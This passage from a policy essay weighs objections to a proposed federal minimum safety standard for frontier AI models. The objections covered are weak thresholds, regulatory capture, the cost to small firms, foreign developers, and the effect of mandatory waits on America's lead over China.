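Companies might treat a minimum as all they need to do. For example, Anthropic could replace its own threshold for automated research with the fivefold one and say it meets the industry standard. A weak federal law could also override stronger state laws. To prevent these problems, Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new law. Liability gives a company a reason to do more than the minimum if it knows the minimum isn't enough. ARI would let a federal law override state laws only if it met strong conditions, and only in narrowly defined areas.

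This is a good argument for setting the minimum higher and reviewing it often. It's a weaker argument against having a minimum at all, because companies under competitive pressure can already lower their standards, and without a minimum nothing limits how far they can lower them.

Another risk is that lawmakers will write the wrong measure into law. An article in Lawfare warns that early laws about a specific technology tend to be brittle, and that thresholds for computing power soon cover many more models than lawmakers intended. A law that used The Last Ones as its measure, for example, would already be out of date.

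A law could avoid this by requiring developers to pass current tests and letting a technical body choose them. An outdated trigger also tends to become too strict, since more and more models reach it. It could then restrict models that no longer add much danger, and developers would have good reason to ignore a rule that covered almost everything. A flawed measure like perplexity is more worrying, because models improved mainly through better reasoning could become much more dangerous without ever reaching the limit.

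Large companies might also benefit from rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei's plan would let established developers write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also asks who would control the regulators.

The tests needn't be expensive. Ten typical runs by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, AISI's harder network, would cost less than $2,000, and a public body could pay to build and maintain such networks. A trigger based on capability also wouldn't affect most small companies, because their models wouldn't reach it. Vetting customers and protecting model weights would cost far more than the tests. But a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's if it has the same abilities, so public help with these costs would be safer than exempting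 small companies.

Le Pogam's concern about who writes the rules is harder to answer, especially for a body that depends on industry funding. Publishing the tests' methods and results and giving independent experts and smaller developers a say in choosing the tests would help.

Finally, foreign developers might ignore the minimum. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why they would submit to American approval, and reports that China wants a global organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States. Governments can require approval before a company sells its model in their markets, but that does little to stop people downloading open-weight models from abroad.

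A mandatory wait could also reduce the American lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed American progress by the full 90 days, it would use up a quarter to half of that lead, and further waits could use up the rest.

Amodei wants to slow China down with tighter export controls on chips while negotiating a deal. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* explains that the deal he proposed in September would require both countries to test models before release and to limit how fast AI improves itself. The two parts may conflict, because China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. However, the United States could offer to relax the controls in return for China's cooperation.

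A minimum that covered only American developers would still be useful while their models were the most dangerous. It would give defenders time to fix weaknesses before foreign developers caught up. That time would be short for cyberattacks, where open models may be only months behind, so a national minimum would work best as a first step towards an international one.
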